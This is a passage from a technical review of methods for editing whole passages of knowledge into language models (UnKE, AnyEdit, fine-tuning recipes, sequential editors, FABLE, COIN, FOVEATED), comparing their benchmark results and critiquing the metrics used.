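In the first stage, all weights stay fixed. Let $h$ be the vector at the question's last token after layer 7, $q$ the question and $a$ the passage. Gradient descent looks for a change to $h$ that makes the later layers produce the passage:

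$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\, -\log P_{h+\delta}(a \mid q), \qquad k^* = h + \delta^* .$$

In the second stage, UnKE retrains layer 7 so that it produces $k^*$ from the question by itself. Write $g_\theta(x)_j$ for the layer's output at token $j$ of a text $x$, $\theta_0$ for its weights before the edit, and $n$ for the position of the question's last token. The training minimises the sum of three losses:

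$$\underbrace{\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{j}\big\|g_\theta(t)_j - g_{\theta_0}(t)_j\big\|^2}_{\text{preservation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j<n}\big\|g_\theta(q)_j - g_{\theta_0}(q)_j\big\|^2}_{\text{causal}} + \underbrace{\big\|g_\theta(q)_n - k^*\big\|^2}_{\text{learning}} .$$

The learning loss moves the last token's vector to $k^*$. The causal loss keeps the vectors of the earlier question tokens where they were. The preservation loss does the same for every token in $T$, a new set of 20 ordinary instruction examples that UnKE draws at each step.

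Deng and colleagues removed each loss in turn except the learning loss, which the edit requires. On Llama-2-7B-chat, removing the preservation loss lowered embedding similarity to the passage only from 99.6 to 99.0, while removing the causal loss lowered it to 21.2. The columns in the paper's causal-loss row are probably out of order, because ROUGE-L is higher than ROUGE-1 there, which is impossible when ROUGE-1 counts shared words in any order. The true similarity may be 46.5. With either figure, the causal loss matters more than the preservation loss. Removing it also lowered the score on separate questions about the passage from 42.5 to 16.8.

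This is because the first stage finds $k^*$ while the other question tokens have their original vectors, and the later layers process all of these vectors together. If retraining shifts the other tokens' vectors, $k^*$ no longer produces the passage.

UnKE retrains both the attention and the feed-forward weights of the layer. Retraining only the feed-forward weights gave a similarity of 95.4, and retraining only the attention weights gave 92.7. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that passages need both, although the difference is small. The choice of layer matters more, since BLEU stayed above 80 for layers 5 to 10 but fell to 53.2 at layer 12.

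After an UnKE edit, the model's recall of the passage depends fairly heavily on how the question is worded. Rewording the question lowers BLEU from 98.6 to 76.9. When UnKE edits 64 passages at once, BLEU is above 99 on the original questions but 60.4 on reworded ones.

### AnyEdit: one vector for each chunk

AnyEdit avoids asking so much of one vector. It cuts the passage $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, either at sentence boundaries or after a fixed number of tokens, and finds a separate vector for each chunk. The vector for a chunk belongs to the last token before it. For the first chunk, this is the end of the question, and for later chunks it is the end of the preceding chunk. With $X$ as the question and $h_k$ as the original vector at that token, AnyEdit computes

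$$\delta_k = \arg\min_{\delta}\, -\log P_{h_k+\delta}\big(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1}\big).$$

Suppose the passage reports that the Eiffel Tower has moved to Rome. The end of the question might lead to the sentence with the date of the move, the end of that sentence might lead to a sentence about the engineers, and so on. Once AnyEdit has all the vectors, it changes the weights to produce them. The basic version changes one matrix with a least-squares formula like MEMIT's. A stronger version retrains a whole layer, as UnKE does.

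Jiang and colleagues justify the method with the chain rule of mutual information, under which the information that the question gives about the passage is the sum of what it gives about each chunk once the earlier chunks are known. They argue that this prevents the vectors from interfering with each other. It does prevent interference while AnyEdit searches for the vectors, since each vector serves one chunk. But the vectors can still interfere afterward, when a single weight change has to produce them all.

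Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, later reran UnKE and the stronger version of AnyEdit. The ROUGE-L scores on UnKEBench from both papers were:

| Editor | Tested by | Llama 3, edit question | Llama 3, reworded | Qwen2.5, edit question | Qwen2.5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Jiang | 30.5 | 28.7 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| AnyEdit, one matrix | Jiang | 93.0 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 80.0 |
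| UnKE | Jiang | 93.3 | 78.4 | 91.0 | 67.0 |
| AnyEdit, whole layer | Jiang | 99.7 | 85.8 | 98.8 | 82.6 |
| UnKE | Xiong | 93.3 | 79.3 | 90.5 | 51.3 |
| AnyEdit, whole layer | Xiong | 99.5 | 77.6 | 97.0 | 51.3 |

Chunking makes a huge difference to the editor that changes one matrix, which goes from MEMIT's 30.5 to 93.0 on Llama 3. The fair comparison with UnKE is the version that retrains a whole layer. It recites the passages better in both papers. On reworded questions, however, its lead of 7 to 16 points in the original paper disappears in the rerun. (The 95.6 for one-matrix AnyEdit on reworded questions is probably a misprint for 85.6. It is higher than the score on the original questions, and the paper's text gives a gain of 56 points, which fits the lower number.)

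AnyEdit has a clearer advantage on the longer texts in EditEverything, which are up to 458 tokens long. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and UnKE all got worse there as the target grew, while AnyEdit remained stable. Adding chunking to an existing editor increased the time per edit by about a quarter on average.

### What μKE and AnyEdit++ change

AnyEdit optimises each vector for one chunk, but changing an early vector also affects what the model writes later. μKE, short for Matryoshka Unstructured Knowledge Editing (2025), therefore optimises each vector for its own chunk and all the text that follows. The targets nest inside each other like Russian dolls, and the method adjusts the weight given to each.

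AnyEdit++ changes where the cuts fall. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, object that a fixed number of tokens can split a text in the middle of a thought. In one of their examples, AnyEdit cuts "6 is the product of 2 and 3" just before the 2. Their method instead calculates how surprising the model finds each token,

$$S(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

and starts new chunks at the most surprising ones. In the example, the cut then falls at the end of the sentence. A surprising token doesn't have to begin a new thought, though, since an unfamiliar name in the middle of a sentence is also hard to predict.

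Tian and colleagues also deal with the interference that AnyEdit leaves in the weight update. If $k_t$ is the key at which the edit for chunk $t$ applies and $\delta_t$ is the change it makes there, they show that the error the other chunks cause in chunk $j$ is at most

$$\sum_{t \neq j} \|\delta_t\|\,\big|k_t^\top A\, k_j\big| ,$$

where the matrix $A$ comes from statistics on ordinary text. The bound is small if the keys are very different from each other. Cuts at surprising tokens do make the chunks more distinct, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for fixed cuts.

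The gains are mostly modest. With MEMIT's weight update in both cases, average BLEU on EditEverything rose from 72.6 to 75.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 81.8 to 85.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. It rose more on Llama-2-7B, from 42.3 to 50.1, mostly because BLEU on code rose from 50.8 to 70.5. This fits the explanation, because cutting a function or expression in the middle separates parts that belong together.

### Why fine-tuning failed, and then didn't

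In Deng and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning was the worst way to add a passage. ROUGE-L was 7.3 out of 100 when they trained one layer and 0.9 when they trained them all. A year later, Xiong and colleagues reported that fine-tuning beat both UnKE and AnyEdit. They had examined four choices that earlier papers had treated as settled, and they call the resulting recipe FT-UKE:

| Choice | Options | FT-UKE |
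|---|---|---|
| Loss | On the prediction at the end of the question, or on every token of the passage | Every token |
| Layers | One or all | One |
| Weights | Feed-forward or attention matrices | The output matrix of the feed-forward block |
| Chat template | With or without the markers that a chat model expects around a message | With |

The choice of loss accounts for most of the reversal. The older method, FT-L, trains only the prediction the model makes at the end of the question. That prediction is the whole answer when the answer is one word, but a passage also requires the model to continue from each word to the next, which FT-L doesn't train. Xiong and colleagues tested both losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the CounterFact passages from AKEW, keeping the other three choices fixed. ROUGE-L was 12.2 with the older loss and 99.99 with a loss on every token. Jiang and colleagues had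 reported 13.1 for FT-L on the same model and passages, so the older loss is enough to reproduce the earlier failure.

Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because Deng's and Xiong's groups both used a learning rate of 0.0005 and 25 steps. A table in the UnKE paper points to the loss as a possible cause. In that table, AdaLoRA, whose loss covers the whole passage, had a ROUGE-L of 92.2, while fine-tuning had 7.3.

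The evidence for the other choices is weaker. Training the feed-forward matrix in every layer gave a ROUGE-L of only 13.5, even with the right loss. But when Xiong and colleagues also trained two attention matrices in every layer, the score returned to 99.99. Training every layer can therefore work, and the low score may come from an unstable training run. The chat template raised AdaLoRA's overall ROUGE-L from 56.3 to 70.6. Its effect on FT-UKE is unknown, because the figures for fine-tuning without a template match AlphaEdit's results on a different model and dataset in all eight columns, which must be a copying error.

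FT-UKE changes the same kind of matrix as ROME and MEMIT. One such matrix can evidently hold enough to reproduce a passage, so ROME and MEMIT fail because of how they calculate the change, not because they lack space. They compress the passage into a vector at one token and fit the matrix to that vector, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the matrix using every token of the passage.

### How large is fine-tuning's lead?

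Xiong and colleagues also measured locality, with a score of 100 if the model's answers to other questions stay the same. Their ROUGE-L results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one passage at a time, were:

| Editor | UnKEBench, edit question | Reworded | Locality | AKEW, edit question | Reworded | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 | 100.0 | 15.7 | 5.5 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 26.3 | 45.5 |
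| MEMIT | 29.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 55.7 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 34.1 | 43.3 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 |

Models edited with FT-UKE and AnyEdit recite the passages equally well. FT-UKE scores about 20 points higher on reworded questions on both benchmarks, but its locality is lower than AnyEdit's on UnKEBench.

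The paper's main result uses an overall score, the average of the three columns for each benchmark. On AKEW with Llama 3, FT-UKE leads AnyEdit by 9.1 points in ROUGE-L and 4.4 in embedding similarity, or 6.78 on average. Its lead over the best rival is 7.05 points when the editors add 10 passages at once, 6.52 with 50 and 10.80 with 100. At 50 passages, UnKE replaces AnyEdit as the best rival because AnyEdit recites the passages much less accurately, with a ROUGE-L of 48.8 on the edit questions. At 100 passages, UnKE's score drops to 75.4, while FT-UKE still scores 99.7. FT-UKE's score on reworded questions also drops, from 65.5 to 49.2.

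The overall score is flawed because an unedited model can outscore an edited one. On UnKEBench, an unedited model scores 49.1 for ROUGE-L because its locality is perfect, while MEMIT scores 39.6. A single average also doesn't show that FT-UKE scores 19 points higher than AnyEdit on UnKEBench's reworded questions but 10 points lower on locality.

Xiong and colleagues chose FT-UKE's settings by comparing 12 versions of fine-tuning on AKEW, the same benchmark on which they report its growing lead. They ran the other editors mostly with the settings from those editors' original papers. This gives FT-UKE some advantage on AKEW, but it also leads overall on UnKEBench and on Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which was used to choose the settings.

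The best evidence for fine-tuning comes from Tian and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, AnyEdit++. On EditEverything with Llama-3.1-8B, FT-UKE, a fine-tuning method, had an average BLEU of 99.90, compared with 75.00 for AnyEdit++. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 99.52 and 85.33. Tian and colleagues say these results show that their way of splitting a text also helps fine-tuning, but it adds only 0.05 points on each model. Fine-tuning already scores close to the maximum on this test, even though the texts are longer than UnKEBench's. AnyEdit++ might do better if it updated a whole layer instead of using MEMIT's update, and the comparison doesn't cover reworded questions or locality.

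### What the edits do to other text

Xiong and colleagues show that UnKEBench's MMLU questions barely detect side effects. Llama 3's MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unedited model's, whichever of seven editors was used.

They therefore added 5,925 test items to UnKEBench and the CounterFact part of AKEW to make UnKEBench-Loc and AKEW-Loc. Each edit has three items. The first comes from a Wikipedia text on a similar topic. A retrieval model finds the text, and a filter checks it for overlap with the facts in the edit. The second comes from a randomly chosen Wikipedia text, excluding the 100 most relevant to the edit. The third is a question about an unrelated triple. The model answers each item before and after the edit, and the score is the similarity between the two answers. Like the overlap score of Liu, Xu and colleagues, this score needs no reference answer.

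By this measure, every editor changes the model a good deal. On Llama 3, ROUGE-L between the old and new answers was between 37 and 63, and embedding similarity was between 77 and 86. Answers changed more for texts on topics similar to the edit than for random texts. With AnyEdit, ROUGE-L on UnKEBench-Loc was 52.7 for similar topics and 59.4 for random ones, and with FT-UKE it was 45.0 and 55.2. On Qwen2.5-7B, FT-UKE changed other answers the most, with an average ROUGE-L on UnKEBench-Loc of 41.4, compared with 51.6 for UnKE and 53.1 for AnyEdit.

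The new items detect differences that MMLU misses, but they don't yet separate damage from rewording. An edited model can word a correct answer differently, so a ROUGE-L of 50 doesn't mean that it has lost half of its other knowledge. The score should be compared with a baseline from a change that should be harmless, such as storing the same weights at slightly lower precision. If that alone reduced ROUGE-L to 70, most editors would look much less destructive. Grading the facts in the answers from before and after the edit would show whether the edit had made any of them false.

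### Adding one passage after another

A deployed model would keep needing new passages. Adding 100 passages at once is easier than adding them in succession, because the editor can find one weight change that works for all of them. In a sequence, each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed, and may undo some of those edits. Deng and colleagues tested sequential editing on the first 64 passages of UnKEBench. Every method got worse as the edits accumulated, though UnKE declined the least. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AnyEdit isn't designed for continuous updates.

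*EvoEdit* tests sequences of up to 2,000 passages, averaging 142 words, from its own MRLF-Bench. Its editor, also called EvoEdit, is a form of fine-tuning with two additions. During training, it adds a little random noise to the vectors that represent the input words, so that the model relies less on the exact wording. After each edit, it estimates which weight matrices mattered most for the new passage from the size of $|\theta^\top \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \theta|$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. It then replaces each of these matrices with a weighted average of three versions:

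$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\,\theta^{0} + \gamma\,\theta^{t-1} + \eta\,\theta^{t}, \qquad \beta + \gamma + \eta = 1 .$$

Here $\theta^0$ comes from the original model, $\theta^{t-1}$ from the model before the current edit, and $\theta^t$ from the model after it. Averaging preserves more of what the model had already learned, but less of the new passage.

The main results measure how well the model answers questions about each passage immediately after learning it. Average BLEU on Llama 3 over the four levels of question was:

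| Editor | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| MEMIT | 36.4 | 34.4 | 25.0 | 15.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 39.5 | 39.5 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| EvoEdit | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.9 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit end far below the unedited model, so a long sequence of edits damages the model's ability to answer at all, as well as erasing their earlier edits. ROME, which isn't in the table, had already fallen to 0.8 after 100 edits. These editors worked from triples extracted from the passages, an approach that had also hurt ROME and MEMIT on AKEW. The comparison leaves out UnKE and AnyEdit, the two established editors that could have used the passages directly.

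Plain fine-tuning again does much better than its reputation suggests. It trails EvoEdit by only 4.5 points after 2,000 edits on Llama 3, and it beats EvoEdit on GPT-2, 56.3 to 47.5. The noise seems to help most when a question departs from the passage's wording. In the final test on Llama 3, EvoEdit and fine-tuning scored almost the same at filling gaps in the original text (86.5 and 85.9), but EvoEdit led by 5 to 6 points on each of the harder levels.

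The flat rows for fine-tuning and EvoEdit show that the model can still learn the 2,000th passage, but they don't measure whether it remembers the first. *EvoEdit* tests memory separately, using questions sampled from earlier edits, and reports that its method also retains more than the others.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who introduce the editor ManiEdit in *ManiEdit*, treat forgetting as the main problem. They describe two ways a sequence of edits can fail. In edit forgetting, each new edit partly erases the previous ones. In general-capability collapse, the accumulated changes ruin the model's use of language and its reasoning, often within a few hundred edits. They report that with every other editor they compared, the model collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. After 500 edits with ManiEdit, the model was within 1 to 2 per cent of its original performance on most of six general tasks.

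ManiEdit keeps AnyEdit's chunks but cuts them at unusual keys. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the keys of ordinary text, it prefers keys with a high value of $k^\top \Sigma^{-1} k$, which point in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Changing the model's response to such a key disturbs other text less. For the keys $K_t$ and target values $V_t^*$ of passage $t$, ManiEdit then looks for the weight change $\Delta_t$ that minimises

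$$\big\|(W_{t-1} + \Delta_t P_{t-1})K_t - V_t^*\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\Delta_t \Sigma^{1/2}\big\|^2 .$$

The second term penalises changes that would affect ordinary text. The matrix $P_{t-1}$ protects the earlier passages by removing every direction in the span of their keys, so $P_{t-1}K_i = 0$ for each earlier edit $i$.

That protection is exact for the product $\Delta_t P_{t-1}$. But the method adds $\Delta_t$ itself to the weights, a step that Liu, Zhang and colleagues justify separately, and in general $\Delta_t K_i$ is not zero. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much the model forgets. In their tests of this, the largest gains they report over the strongest competitor in any setting are 27.8 points in embedding similarity and 8.5 in ROUGE-L.

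Protecting earlier passages also uses up space in the weight matrix. Each chunk can remove one direction from those available to later edits, and the matrix has a fixed number of directions. In Llama-3-8B, the keys have 14,336 dimensions, so 500 passages of four chunks each would use at most 2,000 directions, or about 14 per cent. At that rate, about 3,600 passages would fill the matrix, and any new passage would then interfere with an old one.

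## Can a model that recites the edited passage answer questions about it?

On UnKEBench, UnKE made a model recite passages almost perfectly, yet the model answered fewer than half of the questions about single facts in them. Several papers from 2026 examine why this happens, and each proposes a remedy.

### Passage recall and single-fact recall on UnFine

In *FABLE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called UnFine to measure the gap. Its passages come from UnKEBench and from the two AKEW sets with false facts, which are drawn from CounterFact and MQuAKE. UnKEBench already had short questions about single facts. For each AKEW passage, GPT-4o wrote five such questions, with answers of at most 15 tokens that mention only people, places and things named in the passage.

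GPT-4o also reduced each answer to its key phrases. "City council member and state representative", for example, becomes two phrases, one for each post. The hit rate is the share of an answer's $m$ key phrases $p_1, \dots, p_m$ that appear word for word in the model's output $o$:

$$\text{Hit rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_i \text{ appears in } o\,\big].$$

This is the definition in the paper's appendix. The main text describes a stricter rule, under which the output must contain all the phrases. The two can give different scores for the same answer. For example, the passage about the composer Kathy Saltzman names the New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra among the groups that have performed her work. One edited model answered with the New York Philharmonic and the Los Angeles Philharmonic, which scores a half under the appendix formula and zero under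 the stricter rule.

The other new score, subsequence coverage, gives credit for parts of phrases. It is the length of the longest common subsequence of the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number of words in the correct answer. If the correct answer is "North Island of New Zealand" and the model writes "North of Zealand", three of the five words match in order, so the score is 0.6.

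Neither score falls when the output is too long. Most key phrases occur in the passage, so a model that answered every question by reciting the whole passage would score very well on both. ROUGE-L does penalise extra words, so it is a useful check on the other two.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one passage at a time, the scores were:

| Editor | Passage recall, UnKEBench (ROUGE-L) | Hit rate, UnKEBench | Hit rate, CounterFact | Hit rate, MQuAKE |
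|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.7 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 25.9 |
| ROME | 40.0 | 9.5 | 24.9 | 27.8 |
| MEMIT | 49.6 | 12.5 | 29.3 | 31.9 |
| UnKE | 93.4 | 20.6 | 32.6 | 37.4 |
| AnyEdit | 90.3 | 23.7 | 38.9 | 36.6 |
| FABLE | 97.8 | 53.3 | 66.6 | 65.9 |

Models edited with UnKE and AnyEdit recite more than 90 per cent of a passage but recall only about a fifth to two-fifths of the key phrases when asked about single facts. The unedited model already recalls 20 to 26 per cent of the key phrases on the AKEW sets, so UnKE adds only about 11 percentage points on the MQuAKE set. The unedited model's score is probably this high because only one fact in each passage is deliberately false. The passage about Marek Edelman, for instance, gives him a fictional career in London but correctly mentions his part in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising.

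### FABLE: training on the questions as well

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model learning to produce one long text in response to one question, without storing the separate facts in its lower layers. Higher layers build on lower ones, so an edit that affects only the wording of the output can't make up for the facts missing from the lower layers.

Their editor, FABLE, therefore starts with the facts. It splits the passage into sentences, and GPT-4o writes questions and answers about each one, then rewords the questions until there are five times as many. For each question, gradient descent finds a shift $\delta$ in the vector at the question's last token that makes the model give the right answer. FABLE then retrains layers 4, 5 and 6 in turn, training toward a third of the shift at layer 4, half at layer 5 and all of it at layer 6. A second stage edits layer 7 in much the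 same way as UnKE, so that the model can recite the passage. An extra penalty keeps this stage from changing the vectors for the single-fact questions.

The two stages have almost separate effects. On the UnKEBench passages, removing the question stage lowered the hit rate from 53.3 to 7.6 per cent but left passage recall at 94.9. Removing the passage stage left the hit rate at 55.0 but lowered passage recall to 9.1.

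FABLE's lead in the table comes largely from training on the questions. When Wang and colleagues trained UnKE on the same questions and answers, its hit rate rose from 20.6 to 54.1 per cent, slightly above FABLE's. They call this a slight improvement and conclude that the gains come mainly from their method. Their results support a narrower claim, that FABLE's two stages preserve passage recall better. FABLE's ROUGE-L was 97.8, compared with 92.1 for UnKE trained with the questions. Adding the questions hurt AnyEdit far more, reducing its passage recall to 17.7.

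The training questions may also be close to the test questions. The paper's introduction says they come from UnFine itself, while its appendix describes a separate procedure. Even there, GPT-4o wrote them from the same passages as the test questions, with very similar instructions. A model can answer a question it has practised without having learned to extract facts from a passage. It would be better to train the model on questions about some of the facts, then test it on questions about facts it had seen only in the passage.

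Doubling the number of practice questions didn't close the gap either. It raised the hit rate by only half a point and lowered passage recall to 92.2.

### Later facts are harder to recall

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, looked at where in the passage the forgotten facts were. They used fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaLoRA to train Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on passages from AKEW. The training text was the passage alone, without a question in front of it, and the loss covered every token. They then asked about the facts in the order they appear in the passage.

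Recall fell steadily from the first fact to those after the sixth, by up to 56.0 per cent in ROUGE and 38.3 per cent in embedding similarity. The drop appeared with all three training methods, whether the model was given questions or sentences to complete. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the drop was steeper in the larger models.

Zhou and colleagues call the cause "context reliance." During training, the model always predicts a fact with the preceding sentences in its context, so it learns the fact as a continuation of those sentences. A user's question doesn't include them, and the later a fact appears in the passage, the more text is missing.

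They tested this by inserting the missing text, the part of the passage that comes before the fact, ahead of each question. They first checked that this text didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer had dropped sharply for facts later in the passage, but it almost fully recovered when the text was included.

In one example of this reliance, the edited passage says that the biologist Kalevi Kull was born in Florentia on May 16, 1952, and continues, "According to his birth certificate, which was obtained from the Florentia City Hall". When asked when Kull was born, the fine-tuned model began with the birth certificate and City Hall, then started to repeat itself without giving the date.

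### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce context reliance in a model with one attention layer, trained for one step on one sequence. Two earlier tokens receive almost all the attention. One is relevant to the answer, such as a person's name, and the other just happens to be nearby. Before training, each token is associated with a few old answers but not the new one.

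Let $\rho$ be the attention on the nearby token divided by the attention on the relevant one, and $\eta$ the size of the training step. The theorem sets the strength of the old associations at about $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. After the step, the scores that decide the model's answer are approximately:

| Tokens present | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $\eta$ | $1/(1+\rho^2)$ |
| Relevant token only | $\eta/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ | $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ |

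If $\eta$ lies between $1/(1+\rho^2)$ and 1, the new answer wins when both the relevant and nearby tokens are present but loses when only the relevant one is. For example, with equal attention on both ($\rho = 1$) and $\eta = 0.8$, the new answer scores 0.80 against 0.50 with both tokens, but 0.57 against 0.71 with only the relevant one. The training step splits its update between the two tokens, so removing one removes part of the update's effect.

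The paper calls context reliance an inherent consequence of gradient-based training, which is more than the theorem proves. The result depends on the range chosen for $\eta$, since the same formulas imply that a step larger than 1 would make the new answer win in both cases. The theorem also has only one nearby token, so it doesn't directly explain why recall gets worse along the passage. The theorem would fit that decline if longer preceding text drew more attention, because a larger $\rho$ widens the range of step sizes that cause the failure.

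The downward trend did not change whether Llama 3 trained for 10, 20 or 30 steps, so too little training isn't an obvious cause.

### Splitting, paraphrasing and COIN

If the preceding sentences are the problem, the simplest remedy is to train on each sentence separately. This slightly improved recall of later facts but made recall of early ones much worse, and the decline remained. Zhou and colleagues suggest that isolated sentences lose their meaning because pronouns such as "he" no longer refer to anyone.

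Training on several paraphrases of the passage lowered recall at every position and did not stop the decline. The paraphrases may have added noise, or reworded the context without changing its content. If they kept the facts in the same order, each fact still followed the same information in every version. Paraphrases that change the order would be a better remedy to test, because they would give each fact different contexts.

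COIN, the editor that Zhou and colleagues propose, keeps the passage whole but penalises the model for depending on distant text. For a passage $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \frac{\alpha}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1}, \dots, x_t)\big) + \beta\,\big\|(W - W_0)K_0K_0^\top\big\|^2 .$$

The middle term, the alignment loss, pushes the model's prediction from all the preceding text and its prediction from only the last $k$ tokens closer together. The last term limits how far the edited matrix $W$ moves from the original $W_0$ in directions that ordinary text uses, measured from 100,000 keys $K_0$ taken from Wikipedia.

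For instruction-tuned models, $k$ is only 5. In the passage about Edelman, the five words before "cardiologist" are "He also worked as a", which could be about anybody. The alignment loss may therefore teach the model to predict "cardiologist" for other men as well. The last term of the formula limits this, and the edited models kept their scores on GLUE, a set of general language tasks. But detecting such an error would take questions about the careers of unrelated people, which GLUE doesn't include. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed window doesn't suit every fact.

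COIN reduced the drop in ROUGE between early and late facts from 41.8 to 22.9 per cent, which is the 45.2 per cent reduction that the paper reports. On single-fact questions from UnKEBench, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ROUGE-L scores were:

| Editor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.0 | 22.9 | 17.5 |
| AnyEdit | 12.6 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| UnKE | 16.0 | 24.0 | 17.1 |
| AlphaEdit on triples | 30.8 | 39.7 | 31.6 |
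| LoRA | 20.1 | 41.6 | 23.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 31.5 | 57.3 | 36.0 |
| COIN | 39.6 | 64.6 | 44.5 |

The abstract gives COIN's improvement in editing success as 23.6 per cent, while the body of the paper also gives 25.6. Both figures are relative gains from this comparison with fine-tuning. F1, which combines precision and recall, rises by 23.6 per cent, from 36.0 to 44.5, and precision rises by 25.6 per cent. The absolute gains are about 8 points. Both gains are the largest of their kind for the instruction-tuned models. On the version of Llama 3 without instruction tuning, F1 on UnKEBench rises by only 3.8 per cent.

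UnKE and AnyEdit score no better than the unedited model here. AlphaEdit does poorly even though Zhou and colleagues gave it a considerable advantage by making its triples directly from the test questions. They suspect that separate edits to closely related facts conflict with each other.

The paper credits COIN's improvement to lower context reliance, but its ablation supports this less clearly. On UnKEBench with Llama 3, adding only the alignment loss to fine-tuning raised F1 from 36.0 to 39.2, while adding only the limit on weight changes raised it to 40.7. On AKEW's questions, the alignment loss alone did not help (42.5, compared with 42.8 without it). It helped most when the model had to complete sentences worded like the passage, where F1 rose from 51.8 to 58.6. Some of COIN's advantage on questions therefore seems to come from limiting weight changes, which damages the model less.

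### Do later facts look too easy?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the same failure in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (October 2026). They measured the training loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UnFine passages before any edit. The loss was already lower for later parts of a passage, although the facts there were supposed to be just as new to the model. The pattern remained when they shuffled the sentences, so it wasn't simply that the later sentences were easier.

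Teacher forcing explains this. By the seventh sentence about a musician, the model has six correct ones in its context and can predict much of what follows. The loss is therefore low and the editor changes the weights little, even though the model hasn't learned the fact. Wu and colleagues call this context-induced difficulty underestimation and compare it to underfitting, where a model has learned too little.

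Zhou and colleagues describe a model that has learned the fact but tied it to the wrong cue. In the newer account, the model may hardly have learned the fact. The test with restored text can't fully distinguish these explanations, because the preceding text makes the answer easier to guess even for a model that has never been edited. Running the same test on the unedited model would help. If the preceding text raised the probability of the answer nearly as much in that model, the recovery would be little evidence of what the edit had stored.

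The loss measurements are also limited because they average over all tokens, including repeated names and stock phrases, which any language model predicts better as a text goes on. The account holds only if the loss drops for the words that carry the new facts, such as a date or an employer's name. Measuring the loss on UnFine's key phrases alone would test this.

### FOVEATED: moving the context around

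Wu and colleagues try to make the preceding text a less reliable guide during the edit, without removing it. Their method, FOVEATED, uses rotary position embedding, which is how many current models represent word order. When a model processes the token at position $t$, it compares a query vector from that token with a key vector from the token at each earlier position $s$. It first rotates both vectors by angles that depend on their positions, so the result of the comparison depends on the distance between the two tokens.

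FOVEATED adds a random whole number $d_s$ to the positions of the earlier keys. With $h_t$ and $h_s$ for the vectors at the two positions, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the query and key matrices, and $\Theta$ for the rotation speeds, the attention score is then proportional to

$$\mathrm{Re}\Big[(W_Q h_t)^{*}\; e^{\,i(s + d_s - t)\Theta}\; W_K h_s\Big].$$

All the tokens in an earlier sentence get the same position shift, and each earlier sentence gets its own shift. The sentence that the model is learning keeps its normal positions. The method draws new shifts at each training step and stops using them after the edit. In the passage about Kull, the words about the birth certificate would still be in the context while the model learned where he spent his childhood, but their apparent distance from the sentence being learned would change at each step.

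Wu and colleagues prove that the average loss under such shifts is the ordinary loss at the model's average confidence in the correct token, plus a penalty that disappears only if the confidence is the same for every shift. The model therefore does best by learning a prediction that doesn't depend on where the context seems to be. The proof that the shifts never lower the loss also assumes that the context was already helping.

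Fine-tuning and LoRA can use the shifted loss directly. For UnKE and μKE, which search for vectors before changing weights, Wu and colleagues adapt FABLE's two stages, using the passage's sentences instead of questions generated by GPT-4o.

They tested five editors on two models and the three parts of UnFine. ROUGE-L on single-fact questions rose in all 30 combinations, by 4.4 points on average. Passage recall hardly changed when the question was the one used for the edit, and usually rose when it was reworded. On the CounterFact part with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the results were:

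| Editor | Passage recall | With FOVEATED | Hit rate | With FOVEATED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 99.9 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| COIN, simplified | 99.9 | 99.2 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 98.9 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| μKE | 98.7 | 99.6 | 30.1 | 38.5 |
| UnKE | 85.8 | 89.5 | 29.5 | 38.2 |

An ablation suggests that the shifts themselves matter. With fine-tuning on a subset of the UnKEBench passages, ROUGE-L on single facts was 20.8 without FOVEATED, 21.0 with its sentence-by-sentence loss but no shifts, and 25.1 with the shifts. Shifting queries and keys together gave only 22.1.

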